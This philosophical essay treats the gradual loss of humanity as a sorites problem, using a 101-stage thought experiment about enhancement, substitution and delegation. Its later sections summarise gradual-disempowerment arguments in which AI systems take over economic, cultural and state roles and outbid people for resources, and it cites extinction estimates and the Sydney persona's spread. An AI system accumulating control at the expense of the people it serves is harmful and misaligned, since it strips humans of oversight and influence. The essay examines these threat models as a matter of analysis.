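# Gradual transformation and the sorites problem for human survival

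## The problem and the terms it needs

Humanity could disappear, or lose all influence over the world, through a long series of changes, none of which anyone would call the end of humanity. For example, medicine could alter bodies and minds a little more in each generation, while artificial agents take a few more jobs, and later a few more public offices, and machines make a slightly larger share of decisions. Each generation would compare itself with its parents and conclude that humanity is still here. Yet if the process runs long enough, its last stage contains nobody whom people today would recognize as human. Either some generation was the first to which the word "human" no longer applied and did not notice, or every generation was right and humanity still exists in a form that nobody from today would recognize. Both answers are hard to accept, and arguments of this form have been known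 since antiquity as the sorites paradox.

The fear that machines might bring about such an ending is older than the computer. *Erewhon*, an 1872 satire by the English novelist Samuel Butler, includes an imaginary treatise whose writer expects people to accept any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing at a lower price. The writer predicts that bondage to the machines will come without a battle, "noiselessly and by imperceptible approaches", and too slowly ever to offend anyone's sense of what humans are owed. The same writer recoils from the idea of non-human descendants, and just as much from the idea of non-human ancestors a million years back. Yet Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* thirteen years before Butler's satire. If every child in the human line closely resembled its parents, then a series without a visible boundary has already led from non-humans to humans,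 and few people now regard it as a disaster.

### Enhancement, substitution and delegation

Enhancement, broadly, means changing human bodies or minds to improve their capacities. *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement* gives the example of an office worker who drinks coffee to get through the afternoon's work. Ethicists usually use the word more narrowly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) gives the standard sense as biomedical intervention that improves human form or functioning beyond what health requires. On that definition, whether a technique is an enhancement depends on who receives it and why. Surgery to strengthen an ankle is treatment for an injured cyclist and enhancement for a healthy one who wants to win races.

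Substitution means that artificial agents take positions that humans held, such as worker, official or companion. For example, chatbots now answer the help lines at some companies where human clerks used to.

With delegation, humans keep their positions while machines do the thinking and deciding. A driver who follows a navigation app turn by turn is still the driver, but the app picks the route. Delegation is the hardest of these changes to see from outside. An enhanced person may look or perform differently, and a help-line clerk replaced by a chatbot loses their job, but a fully delegated ministry could keep the same minister, staff and signatures on its letters.

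### Extinction, existential catastrophe and disempowerment

Human extinction is the complete and permanent disappearance of the species *Homo sapiens*. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025), the philosopher Émile Torres says most people understand the phrase this way. By this definition, the species is extinct when its last member has died, which is the same test biologists apply to the dodo, as Elizabeth Finneron-Burns describes in *‘Humanity’*. Some other definitions count successors of humanity as human. Torres writes in Salon (2023) that there are at least six distinct types of extinction.

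An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His version in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) concerns the survival and desirable future development of "Earth-originating intelligent life", a phrase that names no particular species.

Disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. Gradual disempowerment is when this loss happens step by step, without a sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even incremental improvements in AI could cause it.

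These three do not always coincide, which causes a good deal of confusion. Suppose people re-engineer themselves over the centuries into a new species. Torres counts this as one way humanity could go extinct. Bostrom thinks it need not be a catastrophe, even if the new beings could no longer interbreed with present-day humans, and that permanently preventing this kind of change might itself be an existential catastrophe. Or suppose ten billion healthy, unaltered people live on in a world where nothing they want affects what happens. They have not gone extinct, but if the condition is permanent, many would say that humanity has lost most of its potential. Torres concludes that the sentence "I oppose human extinction" is meaningless until the speaker explains what "human extinction" covers. The same is true of the question of whether some distant stage would be "the end of humanity".

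### An ending without an event

People who write about existential catastrophe mostly picture an event on a particular day or in a particular year. The typical examples in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* are an AI system that turns on its makers, an engineered pandemic, and a nuclear war followed by nuclear winter. Each has a fairly clear start and causes destruction that people would notice as it happened.

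The literature discussed slow endings from early on. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) called relatively sudden disasters that extinguish intelligent life "bangs", and used "whimpers" for cases in which a posthuman civilization arises and then drifts, gradually but irrevocably, until the things people value are gone or nearly gone. A whimper starts after humans have given way to something else, so it covers only the late part of the process at issue. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, draws a contrast that fits this process more closely, between decisive risks, which are abrupt, dire events, and accumulative risks, in which smaller, connected disruptions add up and cross critical thresholds over time.

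Unlike a sudden ending, a gradual one has no date, only stages, and the people living through it may disagree about whether anything is ending. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom Convergence Analysis quotes, describes a world going wrong in which there may be no single point when people reach a consensus that it has.

Gradual transformation fits awkwardly with the standard vocabulary. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, begins from the premise that an existential catastrophe is a type of possible event, and a process lasting centuries is an odd sort of event. One could treat the whole process as a single very long event, or date the catastrophe to the moment the outcome became fixed. The philosopher Toby Ord takes the second approach to climate change, placing the catastrophe at the time humanity's potential is lost, even if the visible damage comes much later.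 In a gradual transformation, that moment is the point of no return, after which humans could no longer reverse the process even if they wanted to. It could come centuries before the last recognizable human, and nothing unusual need happen when it passes. Ord compares a related case to parents deciding not to educate their child, where the child does not suffer at the time but the harm may still be locked in.

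### The heap

The name "sorites" comes from *soros*, the Greek word for a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*, the usual candidate for the inventor of the paradox is Eubulides, a Megarian philosopher of the fourth century BC. Nobody knows why he devised it, but the Sceptics later used it to attack the Stoics' claims to knowledge.

A million grains of wheat piled on a floor make a heap. Removing one grain cannot turn a heap into something that is not a heap, so 999,999 grains also make a heap. Repeating this step 999,999 times leads to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap. The argument also works in reverse. One grain is not a heap, and adding one grain never makes the difference, so a million grains are not a heap. Anyone who accepts both arguments has to say that every number of grains makes a heap and that no number does.

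"Heap" is a vague term because it has borderline cases and no known sharp limit. "Bald" and "tall" are also vague, and "human" seems to be too. The argument relies on the tolerance premise, the claim that if a term applies at one stage of a series, it also applies at the next, slightly different stage. Each application of the premise seems plausible on its own. Most philosophers who work on vagueness think the reasoning contains a mistake, but they disagree about where it is.

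Not every slide from small changes to a large one is a sorites. The argument has to meet three conditions:

1. There is a finite series, ordered along some dimension that decides whether the term applies. For "heap" the dimension is the number of grains, for "old" it is age.
2. Neighbours in the series differ only very slightly, or not in any way that an observer could detect.
3. The term clearly applies to the first member and clearly fails to apply to the last.

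The third condition is more important than it appears. Without a clear case at the far end, the series consists only of small changes to something that is still what it was, so there is no false conclusion and therefore no paradox.

The pattern also appears in choices, where the meaning of a word isn't in question. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington, quoted in the same entry, gives the examples of an unwelcome task that one might always just as well do tomorrow and a dieter for whom one more chocolate makes no difference to weight. The gradual loss of humanity both raises a question about what "human" applies to and consists of decisions that people make one at a time.

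### The 101-stage series

An imagined series makes the problem definite enough to test. It has 101 stages, numbered 0 to 100 and spaced ten years apart, so that the whole runs for a thousand years. Stage 0 is humanity today. Three quantities start from zero and rise by one percentage point at each stage:

- the share of an average person's bodily and mental traits that have been altered or replaced since stage 0;
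- the share of social positions, out of those that humans hold at stage 0, that artificial agents have taken;
- the share of consequential decisions, out of those in which humans take part at stage 0, that now go ahead with no human taking part.

At stage 30, after three hundred years, each of the three quantities is 30 percent. At stage 100, the average person has no original traits left, artificial agents hold every position, and no human takes part in any consequential decision. A person who approves a machine's recommendation without examining it does not count as taking part, because otherwise such approvals would be enough to keep the third quantity at zero.

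The numbers are regular so that no one can attribute the puzzle to an irregularity. They are not a forecast. Nobody has evidence that the three quantities would rise together, evenly or at this speed, and real change might come much faster, stall for a century or go backwards.

At this even pace, any one person would see little of the change. Someone who lives for eighty years passes through eight steps, a change of eight percentage points in each quantity. A child born when its parents are thirty starts life three points further along than they did. Nobody could compare stage 0 with stage 50 from memory, unless the alterations had lengthened the human lifespan. In the "forced march" version of the heap puzzle, one speaker goes along the series and has to give a verdict at every step. In the human case, a new speaker gives each verdict, and that speaker's own traits have changed along with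 everything else.

Two further stipulations keep the steps small. First, no step changes a crucial capacity, office or power all at once; each of these changes gradually over many stages. The percentages alone don't ensure this, because they don't measure importance. The 1% of human traits that changes in a decade might be the colour of tooth enamel or the capacity for grief, and 1% of all decisions might concern bus timetables or the launch of nuclear weapons. Second, the changes to body and mind fall evenly on everyone. If one person in a hundred were instead transformed completely each decade while the rest stayed as they were, some people would still be wholly unaltered at stage 99, and the death of the last of them would be the sharp line that the puzzle is supposed to lack.

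With these stipulations, the series meets the first two conditions for a sorites if humanity's survival depends on things like traits, positions and decisions. Someone who thinks that only unbroken descent matters would deny that it does. The third condition holds for the term "recognizably human", which is true of everyone at stage 0 and no one at stage 100. It may not hold for "humanity" in Bostrom's sense, because stage 100 could be full of intelligent life that originated on Earth. So whether there is a paradox depends partly on which term we apply to the series.

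Each quantity can also vary alone, which separates questions that the full series combines. If only traits change, the series ends with thoroughly altered beings who still hold every position and run their own affairs. If only decisions change, it ends with ordinary people who keep ordinary jobs and titles but decide nothing that matters. The case where only positions change is the least natural, since artificial agents would hold every position while humans still took part in each important decision, perhaps through a veto. Extinction is a plausible description only where traits change. The other two cases leave *Homo sapiens* biologically intact and raise the question of disempowerment instead.

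The series does not vary the size of the population, although varying it would raise a separate sorites problem. Finneron-Burns notes that, as with the heap, if one surviving human is not humanity, it is unclear whether two or three would be.

The series raises three questions. Is there a boundary between stage 0 and stage 100, a last stage at which humanity exists? If not, does it still matter where the series ends? And could the people living through it notice what was happening in time to stop?

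## Enhancement by small steps

Suppose only the first of the three quantities changes. Bodies and minds change a little in each generation, while people keep every position and still make the important decisions. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has argued in two books against letting such changes go far. In *Weak transhumanism*, Brennan (2023) replies that most of Agar's case fails if the changes come slowly enough.

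### Agar's case against radical enhancement

Agar accepts moderate enhancement and rejects radical enhancement. In the definitions that Blackford (2021) quotes in *Destiny and Desire*, a moderate enhancement raises an important ability to or near a level that is "currently possible" for humans, and a radical one raises it far beyond that. Agar's benchmarks for what is possible include the speed of the sprinter Usain Bolt and the lifespan of the Frenchwoman Jeanne Calment (1875–1997). Genes that gave someone the prowess of today's elite athletes would be a moderate enhancement. Living for a thousand years, or running a marathon in fifteen minutes, would require a radical one. A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that only the result of an enhancement matters to Agar, not the method.

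The main complaint is that much of what people care about depends on having human-level capacities. Agar (2014), in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, gives the example of Jane Austen, whose novels readers value for what they learn about human beings. Chess is another example. A chip with the powers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov, might let its owner play the machine on equal terms, but the owner would not have spent years developing a talent, as Kasparov did.

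Agar also worries about identity, in an argument that the philosopher John Danaher sets out in a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Remembering one's life is partly reconstruction, in which the brain keeps an outline and fills it in using present knowledge and concerns. A radically enhanced person would have very different concerns. Danaher was pleased to have cycled 120 kilometres on the morning he wrote the post, but a radically enhanced Danaher would find the ride easy and not worth remembering. Agar claims only that enhancement could cut people off from their past selves in this way, and that they would be unwise to risk it.

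Another worry is that radically enhanced beings might have a higher moral status than unenhanced people, and might then be justified in treating them roughly as humans now treat animals.

Agar's argument does not rely on human life being the best kind. He sees nothing objectively inferior about being posthuman, or about being a chimpanzee. But he thinks his own values make it imprudent for him to become either, and that the same is true for most people.

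### Weak transhumanism

Transhumanists want to use technology to take humanity beyond its present limits. Brennan offers them a slow route, which starts from what Agar accepts:

1. A moderate enhancement is acceptable.
2. Once a moderate enhancement has spread and become the new norm, people may add another, and their descendants may do the same again.
3. Enough moderate enhancements add up to a change that the original, unenhanced people would call radical.
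4. So humanity can reach radical enhancement without anyone taking a radical step.

Brennan calls this transhumanism "weak" because of its restrictions, and expects it to disappoint most transhumanists, who would die long before the changes that interest them.

Suppose, for example, that the average lifespan starts at 80 years and each generation lives 5% longer than the one before. After *n* generations, the average lifespan is 80 × 1.05ⁿ years.

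| Generation | Average lifespan (years) | Gain over the previous generation (years) | Multiple of the starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | – | 1.00 |
| 1 | 84 | 4 | 1.05 |
| 9 | 124 | 6 | 1.55 |
| 14 | 158 | 8 | 1.98 |
| 28 | 314 | 15 | 3.92 |

By the ninth generation the average person outlives Calment. The average lifespan has roughly doubled after 14 generations and roughly quadrupled after 28, though no generation lives more than 5% longer than its parents. With thirty years between generations, the quadrupling takes about 840 years, which is within the thousand years of the 101-stage series.

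Brennan accepts that deciding at which generation the enhancement became radical is a sorites problem, and offers no number. People can recognise a heap without knowing where heaps begin, and they can likewise recognise clear cases of radical enhancement, such as telepathy or running at 100 miles an hour. Brennan adds four signs to look for: an ability that no unenhanced human could have, a serious dispute about moral status, a large change in vulnerability, and a breakdown in the ability of enhanced and unenhanced people to relate to each other. Only the first is necessary, and it isn't sufficient. Brennan doesn't find a ten-foot vertical jump especially radical, for example, though it would nearly double the record of 5.4 feet. Whether an enhancement is radical therefore depends on more than the size of the increase. Quadrupling the human lifespan would plausibly change what people want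 from marriage, work and children, while quadrupling the strength of their fingernails would not.

### Step size and distance

The first premise requires more than Agar granted. Agar's definition depends on the level people reach, not on the size of the step they take to get there. Going from 299 years to 314 is a 5% step, but it ends far above anything possible today, so it counts as moderate only if "currently possible" is updated with each generation. Brennan uses the updated standard when judging a single step and today's standard when calling the final result radical. This is consistent, but it means that Agar's approval covers only the first several generations. For later generations, Brennan has to show that the losses Agar fears don't occur when the steps are small.

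The reply mostly works for personal identity. Agar's worry about memory concerns someone who changes a great deal within one life, and a member of generation 28 who has always expected to live for 314 years has no earlier self to lose touch with. But if children don't inherit the enhancements, a baby in generation 28 needs all 28 of them. Brennan therefore requires that the effect of any new enhancement be moderate relative to the person's own baseline, that doctors measure that baseline no earlier than the age of two, and that some enhancements come before birth or in early childhood. Brennan reasons that a very young child has only a rudimentary identity and no settled values, and that people on average remember nothing from before their third birthday. Every life still contains a big jump, but it comes when the child has little for it to disrupt. Agar had already conceded something close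 to this in the letter to Danaher, agreeing that children born into a posthuman society would not face the problem.

The worry about moral status depends on the gap between people who are alive at the same time. If everyone changes together, the gap stays small. But some groups would probably refuse, as the Amish refuse much modern technology, and after 14 generations they would be living half as long as their neighbours. Brennan accepts this outcome because few technologies have been introduced only after everybody consented. Refusers who changed their minds could still catch up in one leap, but the leap might destroy their identity, so they would first undergo an assessment like those that some countries require for voluntary euthanasia. That risk is a heavy burden on people who never wanted the project. The issue doesn't arise in the 101-stage series, which stipulates that the changes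 fall evenly on everyone.

The remaining objection is to the loss of experiences and attachments that depend on human capacities. It concerns how far people end up from where they started, so slowness doesn't obviously help. Danaher asked Agar why people couldn't become posthuman gradually, with each stage strongly linked to the last. Agar answered that an abrupt change is more frightening, but that people have reason to resist a gradual one too if the result is bad. Dementia usually comes on gradually, and people rightly try to prevent it. Agar's answer is still a good reply to Brennan's article, which appeared nine years later.

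Brennan concedes the loss and gauges it by imagining that *Homo sapiens* had evolved from *Homo erectus* only 500 years ago. People would take more interest in *Homo erectus* than they do now, but their interest would be anthropological, and they would still look to *Homo sapiens* for their culture, science and philosophy. Radically enhanced descendants might regard present-day people in the same way. Brennan answers that this loss comes with growth, because each generation will have chosen the change as an improvement.

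### Who does the judging?

Whether the change is an improvement depends on whose standards apply. The comparison with dementia makes Agar's case look stronger than it is. Relatives and doctors who stay well can confirm that something has gone wrong when one person develops dementia, but if a whole population changes, nobody is left unchanged to make the comparison. Agar also claims only that posthuman life would be bad by present human standards, whereas dementia is bad by almost anyone's.

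Agar argues that parents don't let an eight-year-old marry or join the army because the adult the child will become is a better judge of such things. A child who expects to grow up has to accept that adult's authority. But adults who don't expect radical enhancement can reject the verdict of an imagined superior being who finds their marriage or their love of Austen worthless. Danaher compares the choice about enhancement to a game between a person considering taking up smoking and the addict that person would become. The two want different things, so the person choosing now shouldn't count on their future self to protect their present interests.

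Small steps divide this decision among many generations, each of which nearly agrees with the next, and none of them decides on the whole change. The people of generation 0 might well reject the life of generation 28, but they only decide about generation 1. The people of generation 27 decide about generation 28, and to them it looks like a modest improvement on what they have. The last step adds 15 years, which is almost a fifth of the original lifespan but only 5% of what has become normal by then.

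Several of Agar's critics give reasons to doubt that generation 0 should have a veto. Blackford points out that if earlier generations had foreseen today's values, they might have blocked changes that now seem good, such as the fading of many sexual taboos. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews wonders whether an eighteenth-century critic could have condemned modern computers on Agar's grounds, since they extend human intellectual powers far beyond what was possible then. According to the 2023 article *Adapting Ourselves, Instead of the Environment*, technology has already shaped the standpoint from which people now choose the values they want to preserve.

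These points weaken the first generation's veto but add little weight to the last generation's approval. Agar illustrates the danger with the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over people as they sleep. The victims keep their memories, adopt the aliens' values, and sincerely report that life is now much better. A process that changes people's values can leave them contented whether or not it has improved anything, so their contentment is weak evidence of improvement.

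One clear advantage of small steps is that people know more about what they are choosing. Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, argue that nobody could rationally choose certain enhancements for themselves. A rational choice requires enough information about how the outcome would suit the chooser, and some experiences change a person's outlook and values in ways they can't grasp beforehand. Blackford adds that someone who takes up medicine can at least talk to doctors, while the first radically enhanced person would have no one to ask. For this reason Blackford, who is open to radical enhancement, wants to reach it through moderate steps, with pauses to take stock. A lifespan 5% longer is much easier to imagine than one 300% longer. But each step teaches people mostly about the next one, so they could make 28 well-informed choices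 to extend the human lifespan by 5% without ever making a well-informed choice to quadruple it.

### Reasons to want the result

Many transhumanists want to live through the transformation themselves and enjoy a far better life, free from ageing. Weir (2024) argues in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* that this hope combines two incompatible theories of what makes someone the same person over time. The argument is aimed at radical transhumanism, in which people move their minds onto computers or replace their nervous systems with artificial parts.

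On the intuitive theory, a future person either is you or isn't, and this is a further fact beyond any physical or mental resemblance. That fact may require something like an indivisible soul. On the rival theory, which Weir takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, being the same person depends only on how much of your mind or body carries over, and in halfway cases there may be no answer. Transhumanists usually rely on the second theory to explain how a person could survive the move to a computer. On that theory, it is enough for the person's memories and character to continue.

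But Parfit also argued that if this theory is right, it doesn't matter whether a future person is you. Suppose that a technician copies your mind onto a computer and that you survive as the copy. If the technician then makes a second copy, the two are different individuals, so they can't both be you. Neither has a better claim to be you than the other, so strictly speaking you no longer exist. Yet it would be absurd to dread the second copy as though it were death, because making it removes nothing worth having in the first case. So the theory that makes it possible to become posthuman also weakens the reason to want it. If the intuitive theory is right instead, there is again a reason to want it, but nobody can tell whether the person who wakes up in the machine is you.

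One of the replies Weir considers comes from Ernest Sosa, who compares personal survival to a cube. Someone who values cubes and learns that they are just six-sided solids with square faces should start to value such solids. In the same way, someone who values survival and learns that it is just mental continuity should start to value mental continuity. Weir compares survival to amethyst instead. Someone who prizes amethyst for its supposed magical power to prevent drunkenness, and then learns that it is ordinary violet quartz, can reasonably prize it less. The amethyst is the better comparison only if people care about survival because they take it to be a deep further fact beyond mental continuity. Weir thinks they do, but many people want to survive without holding any theory of what survival is.

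David Chalmers argues that if 1% of a person's brain were replaced with a silicon circuit that did the same job, the person would surely survive, since otherwise the everyday death of brain cells might be killing people without their knowing it. The same holds for each further 1%, so the person would survive the replacement of the whole brain. This has the form of a sorites argument. Weir objects that a person could probably also survive having 1% of their brain replaced by a Lego brick, but nobody would infer that they could live on with a brain made entirely of Lego. Unlike the brick, a silicon circuit preserves the function of the tissue, but assuming that this is enough for survival assumes what Chalmers set out to prove. The example shows that surviving one step doesn't guarantee surviving a hundred, though it doesn't show that gradual replacement kills anyone.

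Bostrom has suggested, as a fallback, that people might be satisfied if some parts or aspects of themselves survived and flourished, even in someone who no longer counted as the same person. Weir replies that this would appeal to fewer people. It would also give them a reason to prefer enhancements that change as little as possible, since the point would be to preserve those parts.

In Brennan's version, nobody expects to live through all the generations, so Weir's dilemma doesn't arise. But the hope of personal survival can't motivate the project either, and anyone who wants the distant result has to want it for the sake of others.

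Rueda (2022), in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, examines a principle that would give people such a motive. Gene editing allows scientists to delete, replace and insert genes, perhaps including genes from other animals, and heritable edits can accumulate over generations. Over a very long time, the altered genome could diverge so far that humans and posthumans could no longer have viable children together, which would make them separate species on a common biological definition. If the population changed evenly, though, no couple need ever face that barrier, because members of each generation could still have children with members of the generations just before and after it.

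The Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity states that humanity has a moral duty to direct enhancement towards a posthuman existence substantially more valuable than what came before. Rueda starts from Julian Savulescu's view that parents who are going to have a child should choose the child with the best prospects of a good life, and extends that duty from parents to the species. If a posthuman life contained twice the well-being of a human one, a posthuman future could contain more good than a human future, even with fewer people. A strict utilitarian, who counts everyone's well-being equally whatever their species, might then have to treat human extinction as a duty.

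Rueda rejects the principle on three grounds:

- Many people would refuse to take part, so posthumans would probably live alongside humans instead of replacing them, with a risk of new hierarchies and violence. Rueda calls this the replacement problem.
- The principle is unjust between generations. Earlier ones would bear the costs of a benefit that might never arrive, since an asteroid or a nuclear war could end the project halfway.
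- Nobody knows what posthumans would value, any more than a chimpanzee could work out what humans value. A paradise that humans designed for them might not suit them at all. Rueda calls this the alignment problem.

These are good reasons against a deliberate programme to replace humanity, but they are weaker against a slow drift in which the whole population changes together. There would be no separate group of posthumans to fight against, and each generation would enjoy the benefits of its own enhancements instead of making sacrifices for somebody else's. Even the problem of unknown values would hardly come up, because parents would only have to guess what their slightly altered children will want, which they can do fairly well.

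Rueda recognises the gap and concedes at the end of the article that moderate enhancements might also "surreptitiously" turn humanity into another species in the very long run, but leaves that problem unsolved. Parents in generation 27 can want their children to live for 314 years instead of 299 without having any opinion about posthumanity.

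## Substitution and delegation to machines

Humans could also lose their role without changing at all. Suppose that the only change in the 101-stage series is that positions and decisions pass from humans to machines. At stage 100 the species is healthy, but nothing depends on it. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could happen without machines rebelling or anyone planning it.

### Why institutions serve people

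Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, and they apply the word to whole institutions as well as to AI. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states now broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human labour and thought.
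3. If AI supplies the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence in one can spread to the rest.
6. Enough of these losses would leave humans unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

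Most of the argument rests on the claim that the economy serves people because it depends on their work. Someone in a rich city can buy a coffee every morning because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages, and can pay for it because an employer wants the customer's work. Nobody in the chain has to care whether the customer gets coffee. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. If machines do the work more cheaply, most of the money no longer goes to workers, and companies have less reason to make what workers would have bought.

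Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person has to know which sum to do. AI can increasingly do both. Some of the damage could come before the machines are ready. Students who expect AI to take over a profession have little reason to train for it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people strengthens the case for using machines. Rising wages wouldn't be much reassurance either, since in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues plot, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

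Culture also depends on people to pass it on, so a custom or belief that ruins its believers tends to disappear along with their community. This has put a rough limit on how harmful a culture can become. Ideas that AI systems write, spread and consume among themselves would not need healthy people to survive. Kulveit and colleagues see an early example in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The example is suggestive but weak, since Sydney spread mostly through people who found it fascinating.

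States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues, following other scholars, attribute public education and wider political rights partly to this need. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, which an automated force might never do. "Rentier states", which live on oil revenue or other rents instead of their citizens' taxes, are the closest thing to a test of what happens when a state needs its citizens less. They tend to be less responsive to their citizens. They are better evidence than any thought experiment because they are real cases in which dependence on citizens varies without AI. But Norway became rich on oil and stayed a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before the oil came.

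Dependence on human labor has never guaranteed that workers are treated well. Slave owners depended entirely on the people they enslaved. But even a brutal regime has to keep enough people alive and cooperative to do the work, and full automation would remove that constraint.

### Are institutions aligned now?

One objection to the first step of the argument is that institutions don't serve most people even today. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lost. If ordinary people already have so little influence, AI may not reduce it much further.

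The best reply is that the argument only needs institutions to be partly aligned with people's interests, since people could lose that alignment. Kulveit and colleagues say they don't claim that today's institutions are just or satisfy everyone. A majority that loses most policy disputes still earns wages, staffs the police and can go on strike, so its position could become much worse.

Bad institutions also make the forecast worse. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to influence laws and public attitudes, and presumably would have done so more effectively with AI. A government that can't correct well-known failures is also unlikely to correct a slow and unfamiliar one. The objection does matter for the remedy, though, because protecting human influence exactly as it is distributed today would mostly protect the people who already have the most influence.

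### How one loss leads to another

The connections between these systems might help keep each one in check, but they can also spread damage from one to another. If the economy stops serving people, voters can ask the state to step in, but money from that economy can also pay for lobbying and advertising.

Suppose that AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes the AI companies and pays every citizen an income, so nobody starves. Citizens now depend for their income on a government that no longer depends on them for revenue. The policy has moved the problem from the economy to the state. In the same way, asking the government to regulate AI-made media would give it more power over what citizens see and read, while more direct democracy would leave policy more exposed to manipulated opinion.

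One possible remedy is for citizens to own shares in the AI companies instead of relying on a payment that a later government could cut. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that the English landed aristocracy started the industrial revolution with most of the capital and still lost power to entrepreneurs. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Each company, government and individual may gain from the next step, partly because their rivals are taking it.

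### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth or even grow richer, but their share of economic and political influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich.

People could become relatively disempowered while their living standards rose for centuries. Suppose the world economy grows by 1% a year, the population stays constant, and the human share of income starts at 100% and falls by one percentage point at each stage of the 101-stage series. Total human income at stage *n* is then (1 − *n*/100) × 1.01¹⁰ⁿ times today's.

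| Stage | World economy (today = 1) | Human share | Human income (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 30 | 20 | 70% | 14 |
| 50 | 145 | 50% | 72 |
| 90 | 7,749 | 10% | 775 |
| 99 | 18,974 | 1% | 190 |
| 100 | 20,959 | 0% | 0 |

Human income rises at every step for 900 years. Even at stage 99, the average person is 190 times richer than today. Anyone who judged the process by living standards would approve of it until very near the end.

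These figures also don't show how prices might change. Machines might make entertainment and medical advice almost free while bidding up the price of land and energy, which people can't do without. A person with 190 times today's income could still be unable to afford a field. Relative disempowerment can therefore turn into absolute disempowerment even while incomes look high.

Whether the relative kind is bad in itself depends on what people value. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more productive than ever, with new tools and wider audiences, but are marginal within the states around them. People who care only about comfort might accept such a position for humanity. Kulveit and colleagues call it an enormous loss of potential, because humans could no longer direct the world's resources towards their own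 ends.

### From lost influence to extinction

People need a lot of land, energy, food and clean water to stay alive. Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI-run businesses could outbid people for these resources, while suppliers stopped maintaining infrastructure that serves poor customers. The state might once have intervened, but it would no longer need its citizens, who would have no taxes or labour to withhold. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom they quote, in 2024 put an additional 50% chance on humanity gradually ceding control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three. He expected automated industries to become able to sustain an economy without humans.

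A break anywhere in that long chain of events could stop it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that extinction needs a separate case. Humans live all over the planet in very different conditions, and some could probably adapt even to a severe disruption. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail.

Kulveit and colleagues explain well why intervention might fail, but they say much less about what would happen to people such as the last subsistence farmers in a remote valley. The machine economy might eventually use the valley for something else, but that depends on how far it expands and whether anything still protects the farmers' property. Extinction is therefore less certain than disempowerment. Permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe even if the farmers survived.

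### Decline with and without a crash

In Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk, disruptions weaken a society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. These disruptions are problems that people already associate with AI, such as manipulation, disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and lost jobs. A society could survive any one of them. But banks, elections and public trust depend on one another, and once they are all fragile, a modest shock could spread through the whole system.

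People living through this would see things go wrong for years. Relative disempowerment could look like success, with less crime, better public services and a growing economy. Humans could also lose their influence permanently without a triggering event or a day on which anything broke.

The two processes also differ in logic. If workers load a bridge one brick at a time until it falls, some brick was the last one it could carry, even if nobody could have identified it beforehand. The tolerance premise is likewise false for Kasirzadeh's collapse, because at some point one more small harm triggers it. It is much less clear that gradual disempowerment must have a last moment at which humans still have "meaningful influence", so the sorites problem arises mainly there.

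Gradual disempowerment could also end in a crash, because a population that relies on machines for its food, news and government would have little to fall back on if the machines failed.

### Outsourcing the mind

Delegation could even happen inside a mind. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagines that people can upload their minds to computers and copy themselves. Engineers then learn to separate a mind into modules and connect modules from different people. An upload no longer needs to know arithmetic, because it can rent an arithmetic module when it does its accounts. Later it rents a language module, and finally an executive module that scans its goals and manages its affairs. Modules built to a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more and spread. Some uploads prefer to do their own thinking, but they are less efficient and lose out over time.

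The result could be a rich society of intelligent systems with no conscious beings in it. Bostrom writes that "there would be nobody there to benefit from it". For him, the disaster is the loss of all conscious minds, not the replacement of biological humans by machines, because he thinks a conscious mind on a computer would matter just as much.

An uploaded mind that outsources its arithmetic to an external service is obviously still someone. If it goes on to outsource its other functions one at a time, no single step looks like a death, but by the end there may be only a collection of services, with no one using them.

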